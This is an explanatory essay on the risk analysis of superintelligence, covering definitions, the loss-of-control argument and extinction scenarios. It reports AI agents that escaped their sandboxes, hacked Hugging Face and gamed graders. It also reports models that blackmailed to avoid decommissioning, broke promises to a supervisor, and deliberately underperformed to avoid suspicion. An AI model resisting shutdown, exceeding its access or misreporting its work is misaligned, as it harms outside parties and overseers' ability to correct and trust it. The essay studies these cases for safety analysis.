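# Risk Analysis of Artificial Superintelligence: Weighing Global Catastrophe Against Expected Benefits

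## What is being assessed: superintelligence, narrower AI and global catastrophe

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers and companies are trying to build it, and experts disagree about what would happen if they succeeded. Barrett and Baum (2017) write in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* that, depending on its design, a superintelligence could solve a great many social problems or cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

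Risk analysis identifies what could go wrong and estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do, so that people can decide how to respond. Analysts of a dam or a reactor start with a known object and a record of past accidents, but analysts of superintelligence have neither, so they first have to define superintelligence and what would count as a catastrophe.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

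Narrow AI performs well only in a limited range of tasks. For example, Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, but more precise definitions differ. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written largely at Google DeepMind, set the bar at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult as the standard and divide that adult's intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and speed, each worth a tenth of the total score. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets a higher bar, requiring an AI to be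 as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, lists several other definitions, including one based on whether a system could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person and another based on measurable effects on the world rather than abilities.

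Suppose a firm uses one system to keep its accounts. In its second month the system learns enough contract law to check the firm's leases, and then it takes over planning deliveries. It does each job about as well as an ordinary employee. The system is impressive only because it can do all of these jobs and can learn the next one too.

Breadth of this kind probably comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, Morris and colleagues in 2023 sorted systems into only two classes, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that two were too few and proposed five levels, with a system at the top that can perform every human cognitive task in every domain. Morris and colleagues also held that AGI does not need consciousness or sentience, since what matters is what a system can do, not how it does it. Risk does not depend on consciousness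 either, since a machine without it could still do a great deal of damage.

Genewein and colleagues set a deliberately high bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, a group the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It must also finish in a tenth of the time or less. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because they could otherwise match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. On Alzheimer's disease, for example, such a system would make more progress in a year than the entire field could have made between 2010 and 2020, at least where the obstacle was thinking rather than waiting for clinical trials. It would also have to do the same in law, engineering, politics and almost every other field, so a narrower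 system such as AlphaFold does not qualify.

Software has some advantages over brains that make such a system more plausible than it sounds. Anyone with enough computers can copy a program with everything it has learned, run it faster, pause it, or run a million copies at once. Genewein and colleagues expect these advantages to grow with computing power and think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level. They also warn that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the mathematics of hard problems would still limit it. Nobody can be certain that it could cure ageing or restore the climate, and the same caution applies to claims that it would be an unstoppable enemy.

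Breadth matters to risk because it changes the means by which a system can do harm. A narrow chess program has the goal of winning, but it can only make legal moves on a board. Barrett and Baum repeat an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in which a superintelligent machine has the same goal but can use any means that a very able planner could think of. Omohundro argued that it might keep acquiring resources to avoid losing, even if this harmed people. A real system might not behave this way, but the example shows how a goal that is harmless in a narrow program could be dangerous in a superintelligent one.

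Autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving each step, also changes how a system can cause harm. AlphaFold returns a predicted structure, which has no effect until a chemist uses it. A general model that only answers questions similarly depends on someone acting on its output, though it could help many more kinds of wrongdoer. If the same model has a computer, a budget and a month to work alone, it can cause harm that no person intends or even notices. Copies of a model also share its faults, so one mistake in training can appear in a million places at once. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly sort AI catastrophes by the power of the system involved and find that a different type dominates at each level, so an estimate made for one level is of little use for the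 next.

### The models of late 2026

Today's best models are well past narrow AI. The change came with language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of work on AI and human survival, calls them the notable exception to the narrowness of earlier systems, because a single model proved capable at a wide range of tasks.

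By 2026, the range of AI capabilities was very wide. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They also mention the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and a system that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. Each flaw would have let an ordinary user gain administrator control of a machine.

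Progress on tests of unfamiliar problems has been just as fast. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a system into interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard test software (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, though only with a special set-up (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

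AI models have done less well at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its release, called it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", meaning that it often performs at expert level but falls well behind people on many tasks. Mollick found these gaps harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. The definition of AGI behind "almost" already excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs.

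AI abilities have been uneven for some time. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, now long out of date, at 57% on their scale. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

Current models are close to AGI by some definitions and short of it by others. They are not superintelligent by the standard of Genewein and colleagues, which requires superhuman results in virtually every domain. This offers a risk analyst limited reassurance, because a model that does office work poorly may still be superhuman at finding holes in software, and dangerous abilities may arrive before harmless ones. Genewein and colleagues also note that the first system to qualify as AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks.

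### Risk, catastrophe and extinction

In everyday speech a risk is a chance of something bad. Analysts use the word for a probability combined with a consequence. In the simplest case they multiply the two and add up the results over all the things that might happen:

expected loss = (probability₁ × loss₁) + (probability₂ × loss₂) + …

A one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that kills 500 people and a one-in-a-million chance of one that kills five million both have an expected loss of five deaths. Many people would reasonably treat these as different risks, because expected loss does not distinguish a frequent small disaster from a rare enormous one. It is better to consider both the probability and the number of deaths.

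In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) divided a risk's consequence into scope, the size of the group at risk, and intensity, how badly each member would suffer. Probability is a third dimension. The following grid shows the first two, with Bostrom's examples.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
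| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | an existential catastrophe |

"Endurable" is used here in a technical sense, meaning that the victims as a group can recover or cope. Bostrom classes even a conventional world war as endurable.

Any probability given for a catastrophe from superintelligence is a best estimate based on what people know at the time. New evidence can change it a great deal even if the actual danger stays the same. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because the people deciding whether to go ahead could not rule it out.

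A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that does serious damage to human well-being worldwide. The term has no sharp boundary, but Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, suggested that an event with ten thousand deaths or $10 billion in losses would be too small, and one with ten million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would qualify. The 1918 influenza pandemic far exceeded that upper threshold, killing an estimated 3 to 6% of the world's population, though humanity recovered.

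Bostrom defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This wording is awkward for AI because a superintelligence that outlived all humans would arguably be Earth-originating intelligent life itself. A safer definition is the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

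Extinction is thus only one kind of existential catastrophe. Bostrom called sudden extinction a "bang" and added three other categories. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop further. In a "shriek", civilisation advances, but into a narrow form that few would want. In a "whimper", the things people value slowly and irreversibly disappear or survive only as a trace of what they might have been. A world dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody lived. An epidemic designed with the help of AI that killed a hundred million people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

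### How the question took its present form

Writing about superintelligence has expressed both hope and fear from the start. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) began by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He meant a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, a process researchers now call recursive self-improvement. Good thought this would make the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control.

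Burden and colleagues recount that the discussion remained speculative for the rest of the century. The writer Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 of physical extinction, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected a happy outcome in 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both at the edge of the visionary fringe, or beyond it.

Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the subject a vocabulary and a place among other dangers. It lists ways in which intelligent life might suddenly end, in rough order of probability. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that gets shut down. The inclusion of the simulation scenario suggests how far the subject then was from engineering.

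Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and later wrote at length about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky (2006), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, is the draft of a chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 volume. He chose the word "positive" deliberately, because people who underestimate what intelligence can do will neglect both the danger and what may be the best protection against every other existential risk. He also criticizes two opposing arguments: that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, and that somebody should because it could save millions of lives with new medicine. Both move from what a system could do to what it would do without considering its motives. This criticism is fair, and it applies to much of what people on either side have written since.

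Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took these arguments to a wide audience. Barrett and Baum then brought in the established tools of risk analysis, including diagrams of how separate events combine into an accident. They wanted formal methods partly because people judge danger badly without them. For instance, people tend to lower their estimate of the danger after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, and to raise it if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

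In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatures show that the concern had reached the centre of the field. Critics replied that the statement drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, and that companies gain when the public believes their products are that powerful. The statement cannot be used as an estimate of risk, and its drafters no doubt did not intend it as one. It specifies a harm but no probability, date or kind of AI, and it leaves open what the world would look like otherwise.

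### Four choices that fix a risk question

Before analysts can answer a question about risk, they have to specify the system, the harm, the date by which the harm would occur, and the alternative used for comparison.

It matters which system is being assessed, because "AI" covers both AlphaFold and a machine that outperforms an entire research field. Even "AGI" is too loose, because it has many definitions. A model could pass Mollick's test years before it could do most human jobs. Two forecasters who expect the same future but define AGI differently will therefore appear to disagree about what will happen.

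The choice of harm sets an upper or lower limit on the answer. Every human extinction is an existential catastrophe, and every existential catastrophe is a global one, so for any given system and date

P(extinction) ≤ P(existential catastrophe) ≤ P(global catastrophe).

A person who gives 3% for extinction and another who gives 15% for global catastrophe may agree completely.

Dates affect a risk estimate in two ways. A longer period leaves more time for anything to happen, and the date when superintelligence arrives affects how dangerous it is. Barrett and Baum describe the problem as a race in which society must develop safety measures before it develops superintelligence. A superintelligence built in 2060 could therefore be a smaller risk than the same machine built in 2030, if people used the thirty years to develop those measures.

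The alternative is the choice that people most often leave out. No option has zero risk. A world without superintelligence would still have nuclear weapons and epidemics, and Yudkowsky's point was that AI might be the remedy for some of them. What a decision-maker needs is a difference:

P(catastrophe if we build it) − P(catastrophe if we take the alternative).

The alternative might be a permanent ban, a twenty-year delay, or a rival building the system first. The difference could be large, small or negative, depending on which alternative the analyst assumes.

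The end date chosen for a risk question can greatly change the answer. Suppose an analyst asks how much higher the probability of human extinction by 2035 is on the present course than it would be under a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and then asks the same question for 2100. The analyst gives a 20% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2100. The analyst also thinks that any superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction soon after its arrival, that a ban would work, and that superintelligence would not change other risks. The answer is then 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 percentage points, for 2035 and 0.90 × 0.10, or 9 percentage points, for 2100.

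The analyst believes the same things in both cases, but a reader who saw only the first figure might conclude that superintelligence is fairly safe, and one who saw only the second might conclude that it is more than four times as dangerous. Neither figure measures how dangerous the machine would be once it existed, a risk the analyst puts at 10%.

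## Establishing the hazard: why a superintelligence might act against people

In risk analysis a hazard is anything that could do harm, such as a tank of chlorine or a geological fault. Analysts have to show that a hazard exists before they estimate how likely an accident is. The main hazard that people attribute to superintelligence is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. Nobody can inspect a superintelligence, so the case for this hazard is an argument. It has five premises:

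1. Developers will build very capable systems that pursue goals.
2. Training may give those systems goals that their developers did not intend.
3. Many possible goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to stop people from shutting it down or changing it.
4. A sufficiently capable system could succeed in this even if people resisted.
5. People may be unable to undo a mistake made at that point.

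Because the argument is qualified with "may", "many" and "could", it shows only that, if the premises hold, loss of control is possible even when nobody intends harm. It doesn't establish how likely this is.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a much stronger version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as does Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and led by Soares. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones, and that building one with anything like present methods should be expected to cause human extinction. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene. An objection can refute this version without refuting the modest one.

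### Whether AI systems pursue goals

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to reject the argument at the outset. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that his main point in a January 2025 conversation with Yudkowsky was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he doubted that it had any. He now thinks that most of his arguments at the time were the first ones people think of and already had well-known answers, though he is still too uncertain to press any particular view of the risk.

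MIRI's answer doesn't depend on whether a system has feelings or wants anything. MIRI calls a system's behaviour goal-oriented if the system keeps changing the world in ways that produce a specific long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish does this on a board. It never goes easy on an opponent out of mercy, and when the opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another.

This is a good answer, but the Stockfish example also shows its limits. Stockfish does nothing to prevent someone from closing the laptop while it is winning, because it only calculates moves on a chessboard. To resist its owners, a system would also have to represent the wider world, including itself and the people who can stop it.

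MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue goals because long projects require it. A system that manages an engineering project for a year has to foresee obstacles, find ways around them and persist, which MIRI regards as essentially the same as pursuing a goal. It notes that people who thought ChatGPT lacked goals also tended to think it was bad at long tasks, and suggests that the two are connected.

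The leading companies sell agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves for hours or days, although developers could in principle stop at systems that only answer questions. Persistence is much of what the companies' customers pay for. This premise has more support than the others, but today's agents mostly pursue a task they are given and have no project of their own once it ends.

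### Where unintended goals come from

A superintelligence could presumably work out what people want and what is ethical, but it might not act on that knowledge. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, describes an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. Under this definition, greater intelligence makes a system better at reaching its goal but does not by itself replace the goal with a better one. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

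Some philosophers disagree, arguing that a fully rational mind would recognise moral truths and be moved by them. They may be right, but a developer would be rash to rely on this, since very clever people have served terrible causes.

The thesis shows only that a superintelligence could have a bad goal. Modern training makes such a goal harder to rule out, because developers do not write a model's goals into it. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and engineers cannot tell from those numbers what the model's goals are. MIRI describes two ways training can go wrong. In a failure of outer alignment, developers reward the wrong thing. For example, human judges who are confused or misinformed will sometimes reward a deceptive answer and penalise an honest one, as *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* points out. In a failure of inner alignment,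 developers reward the right thing, but the system learns to pursue something else that earned the same reward.

MIRI illustrates inner alignment with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced people with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once reliably led people to good food but now leads them to junk food, and learning where it came from does not remove it. The analogy is imperfect because developers, unlike natural selection, can examine what training has produced and try again.

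Researchers can now look for such mismatches in real models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's o3. OpenAI trained o3 by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that does what its developers intend will usually behave like one that does what the grader rewards, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs to tell the two apart. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Any difference in behavior between the two copies shows whose preference the model follows.

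The researchers began with trivial points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and tested four snapshots of o3 from one training run. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots followed the grader's preferences more. When the documents described a conflict between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little over the run.

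The same method gave a more disturbing result for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its work only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke it 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time if they said that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any of the documents, so the main change came from the documents about honesty, which led a model that usually broke its promise to keep it in most cases.

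Training a model to cheat appears to make it more responsive to a grader's supposed preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, supplied a version of another OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one point of style, the grader's supposed preference shifted that version's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

In his talk, Omohundro described a precursor of this, a chess machine whose goal is to raise the counter that records its wins. The machine has no need to play chess, because it can change the counter directly. The o3 result is a milder case, and it supports the premise that training can instil something developers did not intend. But it comes from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues high scores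 for their own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some further aim. A hidden long-term aim would be far more dangerous in a superintelligence, and the experiment provided no evidence of one.

Developers also train models specifically to behave well, and it matters greatly whether that training carries over to situations they did not foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which a model can achieve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4, by then an old model, did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

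The training text that worked best for its size was quite unlike the test. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Training on these reached the same 1% with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and also produced the best behaviour on a separate, broader audit. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere, so a developer who checked only the test would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

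In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand.

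These results count against the strong version of the argument because they show developers have some influence over what a model learns and are getting better at using it. The results do not refute the modest version. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, the problem that appeared in o3. They regard aligning superintelligence as unsolved.

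### Why many goals favour resources and self-protection

Omohundro's chess machine has reasons to protect itself as well as to acquire resources. In the talk, he says that unless its builders took great care, the machine would resist being unplugged, because it couldn't play chess while switched off, and would break into other computers to copy itself onto them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that it would resist an engineer who tried to make it also play checkers, because it would then play less chess.

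Researchers call such aims instrumental goals, which a system pursues as a means to something else. *Instrumental Convergence*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares them to petrol stations, where nearly all drivers have to stop whatever their destination. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the danger lies in indifference, since a superintelligence with strange goals could take what people depend on without hating anyone.

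The reasoning about the off switch is simple enough to write down. Let V be how much a system expects to achieve if it keeps running, p the chance that people will switch it off unless it interferes, and c what interference would cost, including the risk that it fails. All of these are measured by the system's own goal. If the system achieves nothing once it is off, it does better by interfering whenever

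p × V > c.

Suppose a chess machine would play 1,000 more games if left running, but there is a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off. It could prevent this by giving up 20 games. Interfering would save 100 games on average, so the machine has a reason to interfere that doesn't depend on fear or a wish to live.

The inequality also shows how the incentive can disappear. If a system's task takes an hour and its goal covers nothing afterwards, V is small. If its goal gives great weight to obeying people, c is large, because disobedience itself counts as a loss. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* similarly accepts that some goals would produce very constrained behaviour, but doubts that systems with such goals would be valuable enough to matter. That doubt may be hasty, because many valuable jobs are short and many firms would pay extra for a machine that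 stops when told to.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, denies that intelligent machines will have a drive to preserve themselves. He argues that animals have this drive because they evolved, and machines did not. He thinks engineers can leave it out and build in guardrails. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers "nothing much" and disputes a warning from biologists and AI scholars about AI that evolves.

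LeCun's point about evolution does not weaken Omohundro's argument, which derives self-protection from the goal rather than from instinct. The point about guardrails is relevant to the argument because it amounts to a prediction that engineers will make c large. Whether they can do so reliably depends on how well training instils the goals they intend. LeCun and MIRI therefore disagree mainly about engineering, and only secondarily about what follows from intelligence itself.

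Models have already produced reasoning much like Omohundro's. In one dilemma that Kutasov and colleagues used, a model has the goal of serving American interests and receives information that an employee who is having an affair is about to decommission it. When models chose blackmail, their stated reasoning was often that decommissioning would stop them from serving the goal, so they had to prevent it.

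Kutasov and colleagues, however, think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in science fiction would. The effect of the admirable stories fits this explanation, as does a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the blackmail is weak evidence for instrumental goals, because the model was imitating a character rather than working out what its goal required. But this explanation is also a problem for LeCun's argument, because a model can learn self-protective behaviour from human writing without having evolved.

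### Agents that left their test environments

Fictional dilemmas do not show what a model would do with access to real computers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models were supposed to work in isolated environments without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls, communicated through channels nobody had approved, and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this.

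OpenAI let three investigators from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. The investigators took no payment. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the results.

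The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Most agents already had the required answers by cheating, but believed the grader would also check how they had found them, which OpenAI's version did not do. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face long after they had the answers, though this did not improve their scores.

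The episode resembles what Højmark and colleagues measured, except that this time the consequences fell on an outside company. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. As the theory of instrumental goals predicts, some agents also set aside their own tasks to gather access and information that might be useful to the group. In its written reasoning, one agent called an attack "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. When a different agent hesitated over a similar step, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

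*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who rejected news reports' description of the agents as having gone rogue. He said that OpenAI gave the agent a task and it cheated. Woodward was right about the motive, but his correction does not weaken the loss-of-control argument, which requires only that a system pursue its goal by means that people would have forbidden, whether or not it rebels.

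The incident still falls far short of a superintelligence acting against humanity. The agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so breaking into computers was close to their assignment. They were also poorly coordinated and got in one another's way. Their goal was to earn marks on a test, which would have given them little reason to influence the world a year later, and OpenAI ended the episode by stopping the test runs and quarantining the main model. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that by the end of July, Anthropic had also revealed that its models had breached three organisations.

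### Whether a system could succeed, and whether people could recover

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence could overcome everyone who would try to stop it, which is much harder than breaking into one company. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) summarizes their view as saying that it would be more powerful than people in the way that people are more powerful than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can beat a person in a fight, but humans have nearly driven chimpanzees extinct without meaning to.

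MIRI describes superintelligence more concretely, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who never rest and think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people. Such a nation would do nearly two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance ten thousand times as fast, because experiments take time, but it expects fast thinkers to need fewer of them. Designers of space probes already work this way, planning carefully and running simulations because each real test is slow and expensive. The comparison is useful, but people understand the physics behind a space probe better than they understand politics or biology.

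Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as people learned to use them. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a system has little power over the world until people give it some. A sensible organisation would first test the system where mistakes would do little harm. It could also limit the system's permissions and monitor it, as organisations do with other software. An earlier essay, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), warns against a preoccupation with the machines themselves and argues from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control them.

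The July incident poses a problem for this view because the agents gained access to Hugging Face without anyone granting it. They did so during a test, when a cautious company is supposed to discover such faults safely. One OpenAI team had noticed agents sending messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related failure in early July did not know how significant that behavior was. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary security monitoring did eventually catch the agents, and that better monitoring might have caught them in May.

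It is uncertain how long such measures will remain sufficient. Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes a METR study of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run inside an AI company without permission. METR expects these deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. Past success in stopping agents is therefore a poor guide to the future, although defenders will also have better AI and might still be able to stop them.

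The premise that mistakes may be irreversible is the hardest to test. Engineers normally learn from failure. In Anthropic's work on blackmail, for example, researchers found the fault, tried several remedies and kept the ones that worked. MIRI argues that engineers could not rely on this process with superintelligence, because nobody could try again after a system took over. Good behaviour beforehand proves little, since a system that cannot yet take over has reason to behave well whatever its goals are. MIRI compares this to testing whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

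A possible objection is that the transition will be less abrupt. Before any system is unstoppable, many should try to act against people and fail, and people can learn from those failures. OpenAI itself called the July incident a "warning shot". MIRI replies that early attempts at deception are clumsy, and that observers tend to take the clumsiness as a sign that the behaviour is no threat.

There is some evidence of small-scale concealment in current models. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a version of its Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also found that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested for reward-seeking and give the answer they expect the graders to like.

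In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), who was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, doubts that anyone will settle the basic disputes before it is too late to change course. A partial solution would be to convince a capable system that nobody is supervising it and then see what it does, much as Højmark and colleagues gave o3 false beliefs about its grader. They are unsure this will keep working, because a more advanced model might notice that researchers had tampered with its beliefs and hide what it would otherwise have done.

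## Judging severity: whether losing control would end in extinction

An AI system that people can no longer correct or switch off might kill everyone, but it might instead govern badly forever, or fail after a terrible year and leave the survivors to rebuild. An analyst who has shown that people could lose control therefore still has to work out how bad the result would be.

Public discussion often skips the question of whether losing control would end in extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means human extinction to some people, and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society to others. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers for a single probability covering both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so we can't tell from an answer how many deaths the researcher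 had in mind.

Estimates can also change meaning as people repeat them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a list from Wikipedia of estimates of the risk of human extinction, which puts Geoffrey Hinton at 50%. That figure comes from an interview in which Hinton, asked about finding a way forward that is good for humanity, replied, "I'm kind of 50-50 on that." Someone could give that answer while expecting nearly everyone to live. Others do mean extinction, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

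### Extinction, collapse, disempowerment and recovery

A failure-mode analysis works out how something could go wrong and which safeguards would have to fail along the way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this method to AI and distinguishes three permanent outcomes. In extinction, no living human remains. In irreversible collapse, people survive but can never regain the capacity for a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous, but they have lost any real influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic means of regaining it.

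A catastrophe that humanity could recover from falls outside all three, however many people it kills. If nine in ten people died, about 800 million would survive, roughly the world's population in the mid-1700s, and they might keep enough knowledge and order to rebuild.

"Permanent" is the difficult word in these definitions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither a society's failure to recover by some date nor a low estimate of its chance of recovery proves that it will never recover. Anyone who claims that a loss would be irreversible has to explain what would keep preventing recovery.

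### How hard it is to kill everyone

Extinction requires much more than mass death. Whatever does the killing has to reach every population, including people on remote islands and in hiding, and keep working while the survivors adapt. An AI that has to kill the remaining survivors also needs electricity, spare parts and working data centres after the people who supplied them have died.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined these difficulties in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous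 and too widely dispersed. They tried to refute this by asking how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They considered only whether an attempt could succeed, not whether an AI would make one, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

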